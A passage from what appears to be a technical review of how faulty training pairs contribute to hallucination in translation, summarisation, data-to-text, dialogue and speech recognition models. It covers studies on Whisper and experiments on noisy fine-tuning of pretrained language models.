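Minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations at width 4, where the judges saw 500 translations per system. It did not improve BLEU on medical text, so the benefit appeared only on unfamiliar text.

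Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that the model gave to each token of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar input, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable at each step. Suppose the random sentence is 100 times less probable after those first tokens. If its later tokens are as probable as the correct ones, it stays 100 times less probable whatever its length. If each later token is instead 10% less probable than the corresponding correct one, the random sentence is about 800 times less probable after another 20 tokens. Minimum risk training seems to introduce a small per-token penalty of this sort.

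Beam search favors copies in a similar way, and a wider beam makes both failures more common. But greedy search still produced hallucinations for 27% of the sentences, so the problem exists even without a wide beam.

Exposure bias can make bad pairs more harmful, so it is better seen as adding to their effect than as a competing explanation. Once a model has produced the first few words of a repeated wrong target, the rest also follows. How much exposure bias contributes on its own is hard to measure. Minimum risk training still left 26% of the out-of-domain translations hallucinated, and part of its benefit may come from rewarding BLEU directly, which is unrelated to exposure bias.

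### How often does it happen with ordinary text?

Hallucinations are very rare when a model trained on plenty of data translates text similar to its training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins trained a German–English Transformer on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate sentences from the remaining third. They removed faulty pairs from that third, leaving about 1.3 million sentences, but did not filter the training data.

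Professional translators then labelled 3,415 outputs, most of which automatic detectors had marked as suspicious. They judged 2,048 correct, found ordinary errors in 1,073, and labelled 294 as hallucinations. Of these, 86 were oscillatory, 118 were fully detached from the source, and 90 were strongly detached, meaning they kept some link to it. In one strongly detached output, a complaint about expensive bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. The 294 cases are 0.02% of the 1.3 million translations. The true rate is probably higher, because the translators saw only a sample of the suspicious outputs.

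Many of these hallucinations disappeared when the model translated the same sentence again. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 suspicious translations, generated ten alternatives for each with random parts of the network switched off, and chose the best by an automatic quality score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair. The researchers take this as a sign that these outputs come from the training data, while most other hallucinations arise by chance during generation.

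Hallucination rates are much higher for languages with little training data. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues had the M2M models translate Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages. They also tested SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest M2M model. The table gives the rates for languages grouped by amount of training data. The median is the rate in a typical translation direction.

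| Model | Little data, average | Little data, median | Medium, average | Plenty of data, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 0.4 billion parameters | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 0.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The averages for small languages are far above the medians because a few directions fail very often. Some combinations without English failed even more often. The middle-sized M2M model hallucinated on nearly half of the sentences from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu, two directions for which it had little or no direct training data. Detached hallucinations are more common in small languages, which have less training data, while most failures in larger languages are loops.

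It is hard to tell how much bad pairs contribute to this, because small languages have both less data and dirtier data. SMaLL100 was trained on about 100,000 pairs per translation direction from the same web data, so its share of bad pairs was presumably similar, but its rate of unrelated text in small languages was about a fifth of the largest model's. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the equal treatment of all directions and to a shallower decoder, which may have to rely more on the encoder's representation of the source.

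Other results from the same study suggest that bad pairs contribute to hallucinations. Switching to another M2M model corrected detached hallucinations less often than loops, which the researchers attribute to the training data the models share. Scarce data and bad pairs probably act together, since bad examples have more influence on a model that has few good examples of a language.

In the study, the M2M models did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text about COVID-19 than on Wikipedia, which qualifies the findings on domain shift. For languages with little data, the largest model's hallucination rate was 0.6% on medical text and 1.0% on Wikipedia in the same translation directions. Its training data covered many fields, so medical text was probably not as unfamiliar to it as subtitles were to Müller and colleagues' model.

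### What happens inside the model

An obvious guess is that a hallucinating model ignores the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this idea with layerwise relevance propagation. The method works backwards through the network and divides the credit for each predicted token among all the tokens that the model used. At every step t,

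R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

where R_t(source) is the total share of the source tokens and R_t(prefix) that of the output written so far.

When Voita and colleagues made an English–French model continue an unrelated French sentence, the source sentence's share of influence on the output dropped sharply, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long. The source kept more of its influence with minimum risk training, which fits Wang and Sennrich's results. It also had more influence in models trained on more pairs, up to 30 million. But the researchers supplied the unrelated beginnings, so the model did not start these hallucinations itself.

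*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in actual outputs. The researchers misspelled words, changed capitals or inserted a token in English sentences and collected 2,200 cases in which the model hallucinated the Chinese translation. The source's total share of the credit for the output was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, by about 0.1, but it was distributed differently. A few source tokens, mostly at the start of the sentence, received most of the credit from one step to the next, whereas in a normal translation the credit moves across the source as the output grows.

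To measure how little the credit moves, Xu and colleagues cut the output into segments of k tokens and computed

s_k = average of cos(r_j, r_{j+1})

where r_j is the average vector of source contributions in segment j. A value near 1 means that the model uses the same source tokens throughout. They trained a small classifier on this measure and on the contributions of the first and last source tokens, using only the artificially provoked cases. It also recognised hallucinations on unaltered sentences. Given one hallucination and one other translation, it gave the hallucination the higher score 91% of the time for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese. Different triggers therefore seem to lead to a similar internal state.

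A model's confidence is a less reliable sign of hallucination. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that a low average probability per token was the best warning that didn't require a reference translation. In Xu and colleagues' German–English test, the same measure did worse than guessing, because faithful translations with rare words scored low and some hallucinations made of common words scored high. Xu and colleagues tested on legal text, which was unlike the model's training data, while Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used test text from the same domain as the training data.

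The legal test is also the closest to an experiment with clean data. Xu and colleagues had cleaned the five million training pairs and left out ParaCrawl, yet 189 of the 423 outputs they labelled were detached hallucinations. They had deliberately picked mostly poor-looking outputs, so this share doesn't estimate the normal rate. Automatic cleaning also misses some bad pairs. Neither they nor Voita and colleagues compared models trained with and without added bad pairs, so the internal signs can show that an output is detached from its source, but not what caused it.

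### Would perfectly correct text be enough?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that error-free training text would not stop large language models from making false statements, such as giving a wrong birthday. Their argument covers base models, which are models fresh from training on plain text. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that it gives a certain group of outputs about the same total probability as the training text does.

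The proof uses a model's errors in judging outputs to put a lower bound on its errors in writing them. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. Any model can judge outputs by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|. Suppose it wrongly accepts a fraction f of the false outputs. Each of these f|E| outputs has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least f.

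Now suppose that the judge also rejects valid outputs that make up a fraction g of the training text. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about g to outputs below the threshold. The valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be errors. On a test with equal parts valid and false outputs, the judge's error rate is (f + g)/2. The model's own error rate is therefore at least

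err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities could otherwise lower the loss.

The bound matters when no pattern separates true from false. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate is, with high probability, at least

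err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of the N training examples whose question occurs exactly once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion.

Kalai and colleagues treat false training text as a separate cause that raises errors above this minimum, so their argument is compatible with the evidence on bad pairs. They also say that some systems can avoid errors. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is not a calibrated model of language.

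The argument applies only partly to translation. A translation follows mostly from its source by patterns that a model can learn, so a model can learn to tell good translations from bad ones, and the bound can be close to zero. The argument may apply to a rare name that occurs once in the training data. It doesn't explain why a model would translate a line from a film as a sentence about kidney patients, although Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar inputs among the other sources of error.

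The bound in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), contains an error term that grows with the corpus. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough, without an added assumption about the probabilities of the facts. The 2025 bound for arbitrary facts avoids this problem because its error terms shrink as the data grows. But it assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, which is more realistic for birthdays than for most knowledge.

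Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that missing knowledge only partly explains hallucination. They asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own. In a second test, with 500 everyday decisions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a typical example, the model must choose whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models choose walking even though the car needs to be there.

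Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequency. Training text links short distances with walking far more often than it mentions the need to bring a car to a car wash, so models follow the more common association. If they are right, correct text can mislead a model when it is unbalanced, and bad pairs that repeat the same target would add to the imbalance. Their mathematical model assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations. Their results show that models fail to use facts they have, but the role of frequency remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the training data.

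## Do the same failures appear in summarisation, data-to-text and speech recognition?

Hallucination appears in all of these tasks, though it isn't always the main failure. Programs that describe restaurants mostly err by leaving facts out, and one dialogue model often copied its background text instead of answering. Most bad pairs in translation arise by accident when text from the web is matched, but in summarisation and dialogue, the way people made the dataset can put the same fault into most of its pairs.

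### Rare faults and faults built into a dataset

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) attribute most hallucination caused by data to targets that diverge from their sources. Targets diverge when developers use a rule of thumb to pair existing texts or tables, and when people doing the task naturally write more than the source supports.

Suppose a share s of the targets contains an unsupported detail, and nothing in the source shows which ones. As with copied pairs, the model learns to add such a detail with a probability of about s. If s is 0.02, leaving the detail out remains far more probable, and the fault reaches the output mainly when beam search favours it. If s is 0.75, adding a detail is the norm in the training data, and the model will do it under any decoding method.

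A built-in fault is also harder to filter out. A program that looks for unusual pairs can find a few thousand copies among millions of translations, but it can't find a fault that most of the pairs share. Training methods that skip the least probable targets have the same weakness.

### Summaries that contain more than the article

The XSum dataset pairs each of 226,711 BBC news articles with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the journalist's introduction to the article, and the model has to produce it from the text that follows. Journalists often put facts into this sentence that appear nowhere else in the article.

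Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to compare summaries of 500 test articles with the articles themselves. They counted a hallucination only if all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported.

| Author of the summary | Adds information | Misstates the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
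| Recurrent network that can copy words | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained on plain text | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |

The models added information about as often as the journalists did, but the models' additions were much less accurate because they were guesses rather than known facts. For an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, the journalist's summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which the article doesn't mention. One model produced a summary in which he was called Nigel, led another party and won the election.

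The pretrained Transformer was the best at adding correct information that the article lacked, but only 7.8% of its summaries went beyond the article and were still true, while 26.9% stayed within it. A first name that the article omits is much like the stranger's birthday in Kalai and colleagues' argument, because it can't be inferred from patterns in the text.

The similar totals suggest that the models learned the habit from their references but don't prove it, because all four trained on the same references. The references also can't explain why the models misstated the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak understanding of the document.

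*FEQA* (2020) gives some further support, reporting that models trained on XSum mostly add information, while models trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories more often contradict the source. But the datasets also differ in other ways, including how freely their summaries reword the article. Ladhak and colleagues' retraining test on New York Times summaries is stronger evidence, because removing suspect pairs cut the rate of invented names by more than two thirds. Maynez and colleagues did not retrain any model on corrected references.

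Filtering XSum in the same way would leave only about 47,000 of its 204,045 training pairs, if they have fully supported summaries as often as the 500 test pairs do. Choosing among finished outputs also helps little. When Maynez and colleagues took the best-supported of the four models' summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose only from 26.9% to 31.5%.

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is poor at detecting this problem because it measures overlap with a reference summary that often contains unsupported details itself. Its correlation with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness was at most 0.20, compared with 0.43 for a program that estimates whether the article implies the summary.

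### Restaurant descriptions with missing facts

The E2E dataset allows a more direct test. Its inputs are short lists of facts about a restaurant, such as its name, food, area and price range. Crowd workers turned the lists into descriptions, about eight for each list, and often got something wrong. One worker described a riverside coffee shop with prices under £20 as being in the city centre and left out the price. The dataset's creators judged about 40% of the pairs to be faulty.

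Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, used a program that searched each description for the facts it contains and rewrote the list to match. For the coffee shop, it changed the area to the city centre and deleted the price. The program made mistakes, most of them small, in 39 of the 200 pairs that the researchers checked by hand.

They then trained a recurrent encoder-decoder called TGen on the original pairs and on the corrected ones. To measure its errors, they used the slot error rate,

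SER = (added + missing + wrong facts) / (facts in the input)

The original training pairs had a rate of 17.69%. The table gives TGen's errors on the original test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
| Only added facts corrected | 0.01% | 13.08% | 0.00% | 13.09% |
| Only missing facts corrected | 0.14% | 2.26% | 0.22% | 2.61% |
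| Fully corrected | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% |

Correcting the data removed 94% of the errors, nearly all of them omissions, which shows that a model can learn to omit facts from human-written training texts that omit them. The experiment doesn't show that cleaner data reduces hallucination, because added facts were rare from the start and became slightly more common. BLEU only faintly reflected the improvement, rising from 63.4 to 65.9.

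Correcting the training data also reduced errors more than checking the output did. With the original data, adding a component that picks the candidate output with the fewest apparent errors lowered the error rate from 15.94% to 4.27%. Correcting the data without adding that component lowered it to 0.97%, and doing both lowered it to 0.12%.

The improvement may not come entirely from more accurate training data, because the correction also raised the number of different input lists in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362, giving the model more varied examples. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy matters more, because the error rate also fell from 10.31% to 1.72% on a corrected and equally varied test set. But the model in that comparison had still trained on the more varied lists. Separating the two effects would require a training set with the new lists and the old error rate.

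The benefit also depends on the model, and cleaning the pairs helps little if the network has trouble with the task itself. SC-LSTM, a network with a mechanism for tracking which facts it has expressed, made errors on 31.5% of the facts with the original data and 29.4% with the corrected data. Dušek and colleagues suspect that it relies too heavily on replacing names and values with placeholders, which this dataset allows for only some of the facts.

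### Conversations that leave the background text behind

Some dialogue datasets come from crowd workers who chat about a topic with a background passage in front of them. A model trained on these chats learns to produce each reply from the passage and the conversation so far. The workers had little incentive to stick to the passage, and many preferred to talk about themselves.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether hallucinations come from the data or the models. Two linguists judged 200 human replies from each of three datasets and 200 replies from each of three models trained on them. The table gives the share of replies that the passage did not fully support.

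| Author of the reply | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 clearly hallucinated more than the people who wrote the replies it learned from. With samples of 200, differences below about nine points could be due to chance, so the evidence that DoHA hallucinates more than its training data is clear only for TopicalChat. CTRL hallucinated about as often as its training data on two datasets and much less often on the third.

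CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with extra tokens that steer it towards objective replies supported by the passage. It trained on the same conversations as plain GPT-2, so the large gap between them on Wizard of Wikipedia can't come from the data. But CTRL's low rate came with a different failure. The linguists judged 42.0% of its replies on that dataset to be faithful to the passage but unhelpful in the conversation, compared with 8.5% of human replies. Most of these CTRL replies copied large parts or all of the passage.

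Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the amplification, including exposure bias and the decoding method, but they didn't test them. The decoding method is a plausible cause because they sampled only from the most probable tokens, those that together hold 60% of the probability. If most human replies in a situation open with an opinion, this method can exclude the less common openings and make opinion openings even more common. Plain sampling from the same models would show how much of the excess comes from decoding.

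Whether such replies are faults depends on what the system is for. Between 51% and 62% of the unsupported human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which are normal in conversation. Ji and colleagues point out that developers tolerate more unsupported content in dialogue than in summaries because they also want the system to be engaging. A model that claims such experiences has learned the task as its training data define it, even if nobody wanted it to make those claims.

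### Sentences that nobody spoke

OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) cut each recording into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that falls within it. They removed transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, and pairs in which the speech and transcript were in different languages. When they later inspected the sources on which an early model did worst, they still found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio.

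The model remains popular. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, people download the large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month.

For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of interviews through Whisper twice in April and May 2023 to measure how often its transcripts contained invented text. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. A program looked for extra text that differed between the two runs, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but Whisper added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the first run and an egg wash in the second.

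The invented text was harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained any. Some of it described violence, some included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some read like a news broadcast or directed the reader to a website. Because the rest of the transcript is often accurate, someone reading a medical note or court record would have little reason to doubt these additions.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the transcripts for people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. Pauses and background noise took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia on average, compared with 15% for the others. A larger share of time without speech predicted more invented text, even after the researchers accounted for aphasia and other speaker traits.

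The 1.4% is probably an understimate, because the search missed any text that Whisper invented in the same words both times, which may be especially common with stock phrases. The figure is also out of date, since by December 2023 Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings.

Koenecke and colleagues found no such inventions when they tested speech recognisers from five other companies on the same 187 recordings, and they concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That test favoured the competitors because it used only recordings on which Whisper had failed. More recent systems from other developers do have the problem. In a test reported in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise.

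Whisper invents text far more often when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested the large-v3 model with greedy search and without its usual fallback settings. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% for all three. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on a different test set. An earlier test by Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found 40.3%. The figures depend on the sounds, the settings and the definition of an empty transcript, so they can't show whether Whisper has become better or worse.

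### What do the transcripts contribute?

The clearest evidence that Whisper learned a fault from its transcripts concerns speakers' names. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that the models often wrote plausible but wrong names for speakers. Many of the web transcripts used for training name each speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without these names removed the behaviour. They give no rates. The case closely resembles XSum, because the transcribers knew names that the model usually could not infer from the audio.

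Experiments on other models show how much bad transcripts can harm overall accuracy. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of Whisper's design on two million hours of English web audio and then on filtered versions of the same collection. The word error rate is the average over 14 tests.

| Training data | Hours | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English audio and text, no quality filter | 2,010,000 | 37.2% |
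| Without all-capital or all-lowercase transcripts | 1,368,000 | 32.4% |
| Without transcripts that repeat lines | 1,208,000 | 22.7% |
| Without transcripts that differ strongly from a machine's | 909,000 | 20.7% |

The last filter compares each uploaded transcript with an automatic one and drops the pair if too many words differ. It removed more than half of the audio and still gave the lowest error rate.

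Ngo and colleagues did not count hallucinations, so it isn't clear how many of the avoided errors were invented text. Even a few transcripts in which the model got stuck repeating itself could account for much of the difference. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that a Malaysian version of Whisper had a word error rate of 60.7% on one test. Excluding the roughly 1% of clips on which it repeated a token six or more times in a row lowered the rate to 33.9%.

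Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, found a much smaller benefit from filtering. They collected 90,000 hours of Japanese web audio in 72 million segments. More than three million segments, about 4%, had transcripts unrelated to the speech. Training a model on all the data and then continuing on a filtered subset reduced the character error rate by at most 6.4% in relative terms. Keeping only the pairs with almost perfect agreement helped less, probably because it also removed correct transcripts of difficult speech.

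The design of Matsuura and Mimura's model may explain part of the difference from Ngo and colleagues' result. The model labels short stretches of audio and has no decoder that continues its own output, so it is less able to invent text. It had also already learned from the bad pairs before filtering began, whereas Ngo and colleagues trained a new model on each version of the data.

Frieske and Shi's audiobook experiment showed that mismatched transcripts can cause hallucinations, but because its errors were artificial, it can't show how many of Whisper's hallucinations have this cause.

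*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on speech and on thousands of clips of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. It tested 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 extra clips of a synthetic voice speaking phrases that Whisper typically invents. With the extra clips, the model produced text for real recordings without speech less often in 31 of the 33 pairs. In 32 pairs, it also recognised the phrases more often when they were actually spoken.

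Most models trained without the extra clips still wrote words for nearly as many recordings without speech as before, and they recognised fewer spoken phrases. The model with the lowest rate wrote words for only 7.1% of those recordings, but it recognised just 29.2% of the phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original Whisper. It had learned to write less, whether or not anyone was speaking. Training pairs therefore strongly affect how Whisper handles recordings without speech. This doesn't prove that bad pairs caused the original fault, since good examples can correct a fault whatever its cause.

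### The subtitle explanation

Many people suspect that Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over silence because it learned from video subtitles that contain the phrase where nobody is speaking. Its outputs are consistent with this. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* examined 4,421 recordings without speech, and 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of known invented phrases. Only about a fifth did for recordings from the same collection that contained speech.

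Koenecke and colleagues connect these phrases with news reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. But Whisper transcribed those videos after it was trained, so the reports don't show what was in its own training data. OpenAI has not released that data, so outsiders can't search it for the phrases.

A model could also learn to insert a stock phrase without any bad training pairs. People say "thank you for watching" at the end of videos, so correct transcripts include it. When the audio contains no usable information, the decoder may output whatever text was common in training. The subtitle explanation also doesn't cover all invented text, since recipes and made-up relatives aren't stock phrases.

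The way Radford and colleagues handled silence could have increased the effect of stray subtitles on Whisper. They trained the model to produce a special marker for segments without speech, but used only some of these segments. If they identified silent segments by their empty transcripts, they dropped some of the correct examples and kept every silent segment with stray text. For example, if 5% of all silent segments had stray text and one in ten of the others stayed in the training set, stray text would appear in 34% of the silent segments the model saw.

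Ngo and colleagues have published their list of recordings and their training code, which would allow a direct test. A researcher could train one model on all of the data and another on the same data with the subtitles over silence or music removed, then count the stock phrases each model produces when nobody is speaking.

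## Do large pretrained language models withstand bad pairs in fine-tuning?

Large pretrained models withstand random mismatches fairly well when translating, but they readily pick up faults that follow a pattern. In one experiment, researchers replaced up to 40% of the references with unrelated sentences, and a model with 7 billion parameters lost at most two BLEU points. In another, the same model learned to translate literally from targets that had been translated word by word. Even a correct target can cause hallucination if the model doesn't already know the facts in it.

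### What fine-tuning has left to teach

Most of the translation models in the earlier experiments started from random weights and had to learn both languages from the training pairs. A large language model has already been trained on text in many languages, so fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of task-specific pairs) mostly has to teach it which of its abilities to use.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, measured how few pairs are needed to fine-tune a language model for translation. They used Meta's Llama-2 7B, which had learned only to continue text. Before fine-tuning, it sometimes began with an acceptable translation but then kept writing. They trained it on 32 human-translated pairs across ten translation directions and tested it on eleven directions. It matched or beat three general-purpose chat models, including Meta's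 chat version of Llama-2.

More pairs helped only a little. Going from 32 pairs to 1,024 raised the average COMET score by 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and going to about 75,000 added another 0.5. The model can't have learned to translate from three or four pairs per direction, so it must already have had the ability. Training in one direction was often enough. After training only on German to English or Chinese to English, the model translated into English from all the tested languages with at least 98.6% of the COMET score it reached after training on all ten directions.

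Fine-tuning helped much less with languages the model could barely use beforehand. With 1,024 English-Icelandic or English-Hausa pairs, the model learned to write words in those languages, but its translations often differed greatly in meaning from the source.

A bad pair can therefore do less damage to the model's grasp of a language it knows well. But if the model can learn the task from a few pairs, a few with the same fault may teach it the wrong task.

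### Unrelated references in translation

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests random mismatches on pretrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Its translation data consists of 20,000 English–French pairs, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the French references replaced by unrelated French sentences. For example, "Swimming at night is dangerous" was paired with a French sentence about the strawberry season.

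They also corrupted two other tasks, each with 10,000 training examples. In question answering, where the model extracts an answer from a passage, they replaced answers with ones picked at random from other examples. In sentiment classification, they swapped "positive" and "negative" labels on reviews. The table gives BLEU for translation, F1 (a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the correct answer) for question answering, and the percentage correct for sentiment.

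| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | GPT-2 | 0.31 | 5.08 | 3.79 | 2.47 | 1.84 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 18.34 | 44.80 | 43.52 | 42.44 | 42.68 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 16.57 | 51.95 | 51.86 | 49.95 | 50.37 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 8.11 | 35.51 | 33.68 | 32.64 | 31.58 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 41.02 | 68.00 | 60.91 | 51.9 | 49.72 |
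| Questions | Llama-2 | 20.00 | 85.72 | 79.00 | 52.2 | 73.93 |
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 0.12 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 70.00 | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 1.13 | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 |

In translation, Llama-2 and Qwen2 lost at most 2.4 BLEU points, while GPT-2 lost almost two thirds of its already very low score. Typing and grammar errors in the English source barely affected any translation scores, which agrees with the older finding that faults in the source do less harm.

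Llama-2 may not resist bad pairs much better than networks trained from scratch. Khayrallah and Koehn's recurrent model lost 4% of its BLEU score when shuffled pairs made up a third of its training mixture, and Llama-2 lost about 4% with 30% unrelated references. The comparison is loose, since Khayrallah and Koehn kept all their clean pairs and the test sets differ. Pretraining clearly reduced the amount of clean data the model needed. Llama-2 had only 14,000 good pairs at the 30% level, whereas the recurrent model had millions.

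Natural noise seems to do little harm as well. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) used an automatic quality score to filter the translation pairs in a language model's training data. Filtering clearly improved English-to-Chinese translation and slightly improved English-to-Indonesian, but it did not help in the other directions. The paper concludes that language models are quite resilient to noisy data at this scale. The filtered set was slightly smaller, which may hide part of the benefit of filtering.

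### Why were the question-answering scores so erratic?

Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 when 30% of the answers in its fine-tuning data were wrong, but it was 73.9 when 40% were wrong. More noise shouldn't help, so something besides the noise rate must have affected the result.

The size of the loss is also surprising. If 40% of the answers are random, a model that learns the true frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.6 and spreads the rest over thousands of others. The experiments used greedy search, which would still pick the correct answer. The correct sentiment label would also be more probable than the wrong one, at 60% to 40%. A large loss therefore means the model did not simply learn the proportions in its data. It may have memorised individual wrong answers, or training may have become unstable.

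Chance differences between training runs are part of the explanation. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 sentiment experiment at 40% noise with three other random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the examples. The three models scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, though all three seeds gave at least 94% on clean data. If changing the seed can change the sentiment score this much, a single score for question answering is weak evidence of the effect of 10 percentage points more noise.

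The training settings may have added to the instability. Llama-2 was trained on question answering with ten times the learning rate of the other two models and a quarter of their batch size. Peng and Jin found that noisy data needs larger batches so that random errors can cancel out. Rerunning the Llama-2 test with the other models' settings would show whether the settings contributed.

The researchers' choice of examples to corrupt may also have made the damage worse. In an additional test with 40% wrong labels, GPT-2 scored 82.3% when they swapped the labels of randomly chosen reviews and 75.5% when they swapped the labels of the reviews with the most influence on training. The score in the main results matches the lower one. If the other tasks used the same method, their results overstate the harm from random errors.

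### Model size or something else?

Larger models held up better in translation, but *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* can't show that size was the reason, because their training also differed. The paper updated all of GPT-2's weights over 30 passes through the translation data. For Qwen2 and Llama-2, it used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains added matrices, with 3 passes for Qwen2 and 10 for Llama-2. GPT-2 therefore had more chances to memorise the wrong references.

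The researchers compared tuning methods only on GPT-2's sentiment task. With 40% wrong labels, accuracy was 75.5% when they updated all the weights and 73.9% when they trained only added matrices. This doesn't show whether the tuning method matters for translation, where there is far more text to memorise. The researchers also cite an experiment by Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) in which methods that train few parameters were generally more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning.

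The models' knowledge of French more likely explains this than their size does. Qwen2 has only four times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Llama-2 has about 14 times as many as Qwen2, yet Qwen2 behaved much like Llama-2. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2 and Llama-2 could already translate to some extent, with BLEU scores of 17 to 18, while GPT-2 scored 0.31. GPT-2 had to learn French from the noisy pairs, much like a model trained from scratch on a tiny corpus.

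The researchers also looked for the damage inside the networks. They compared each layer of a model trained on noisy data with the same layer of a model trained on clean data, using a similarity score called CKA:

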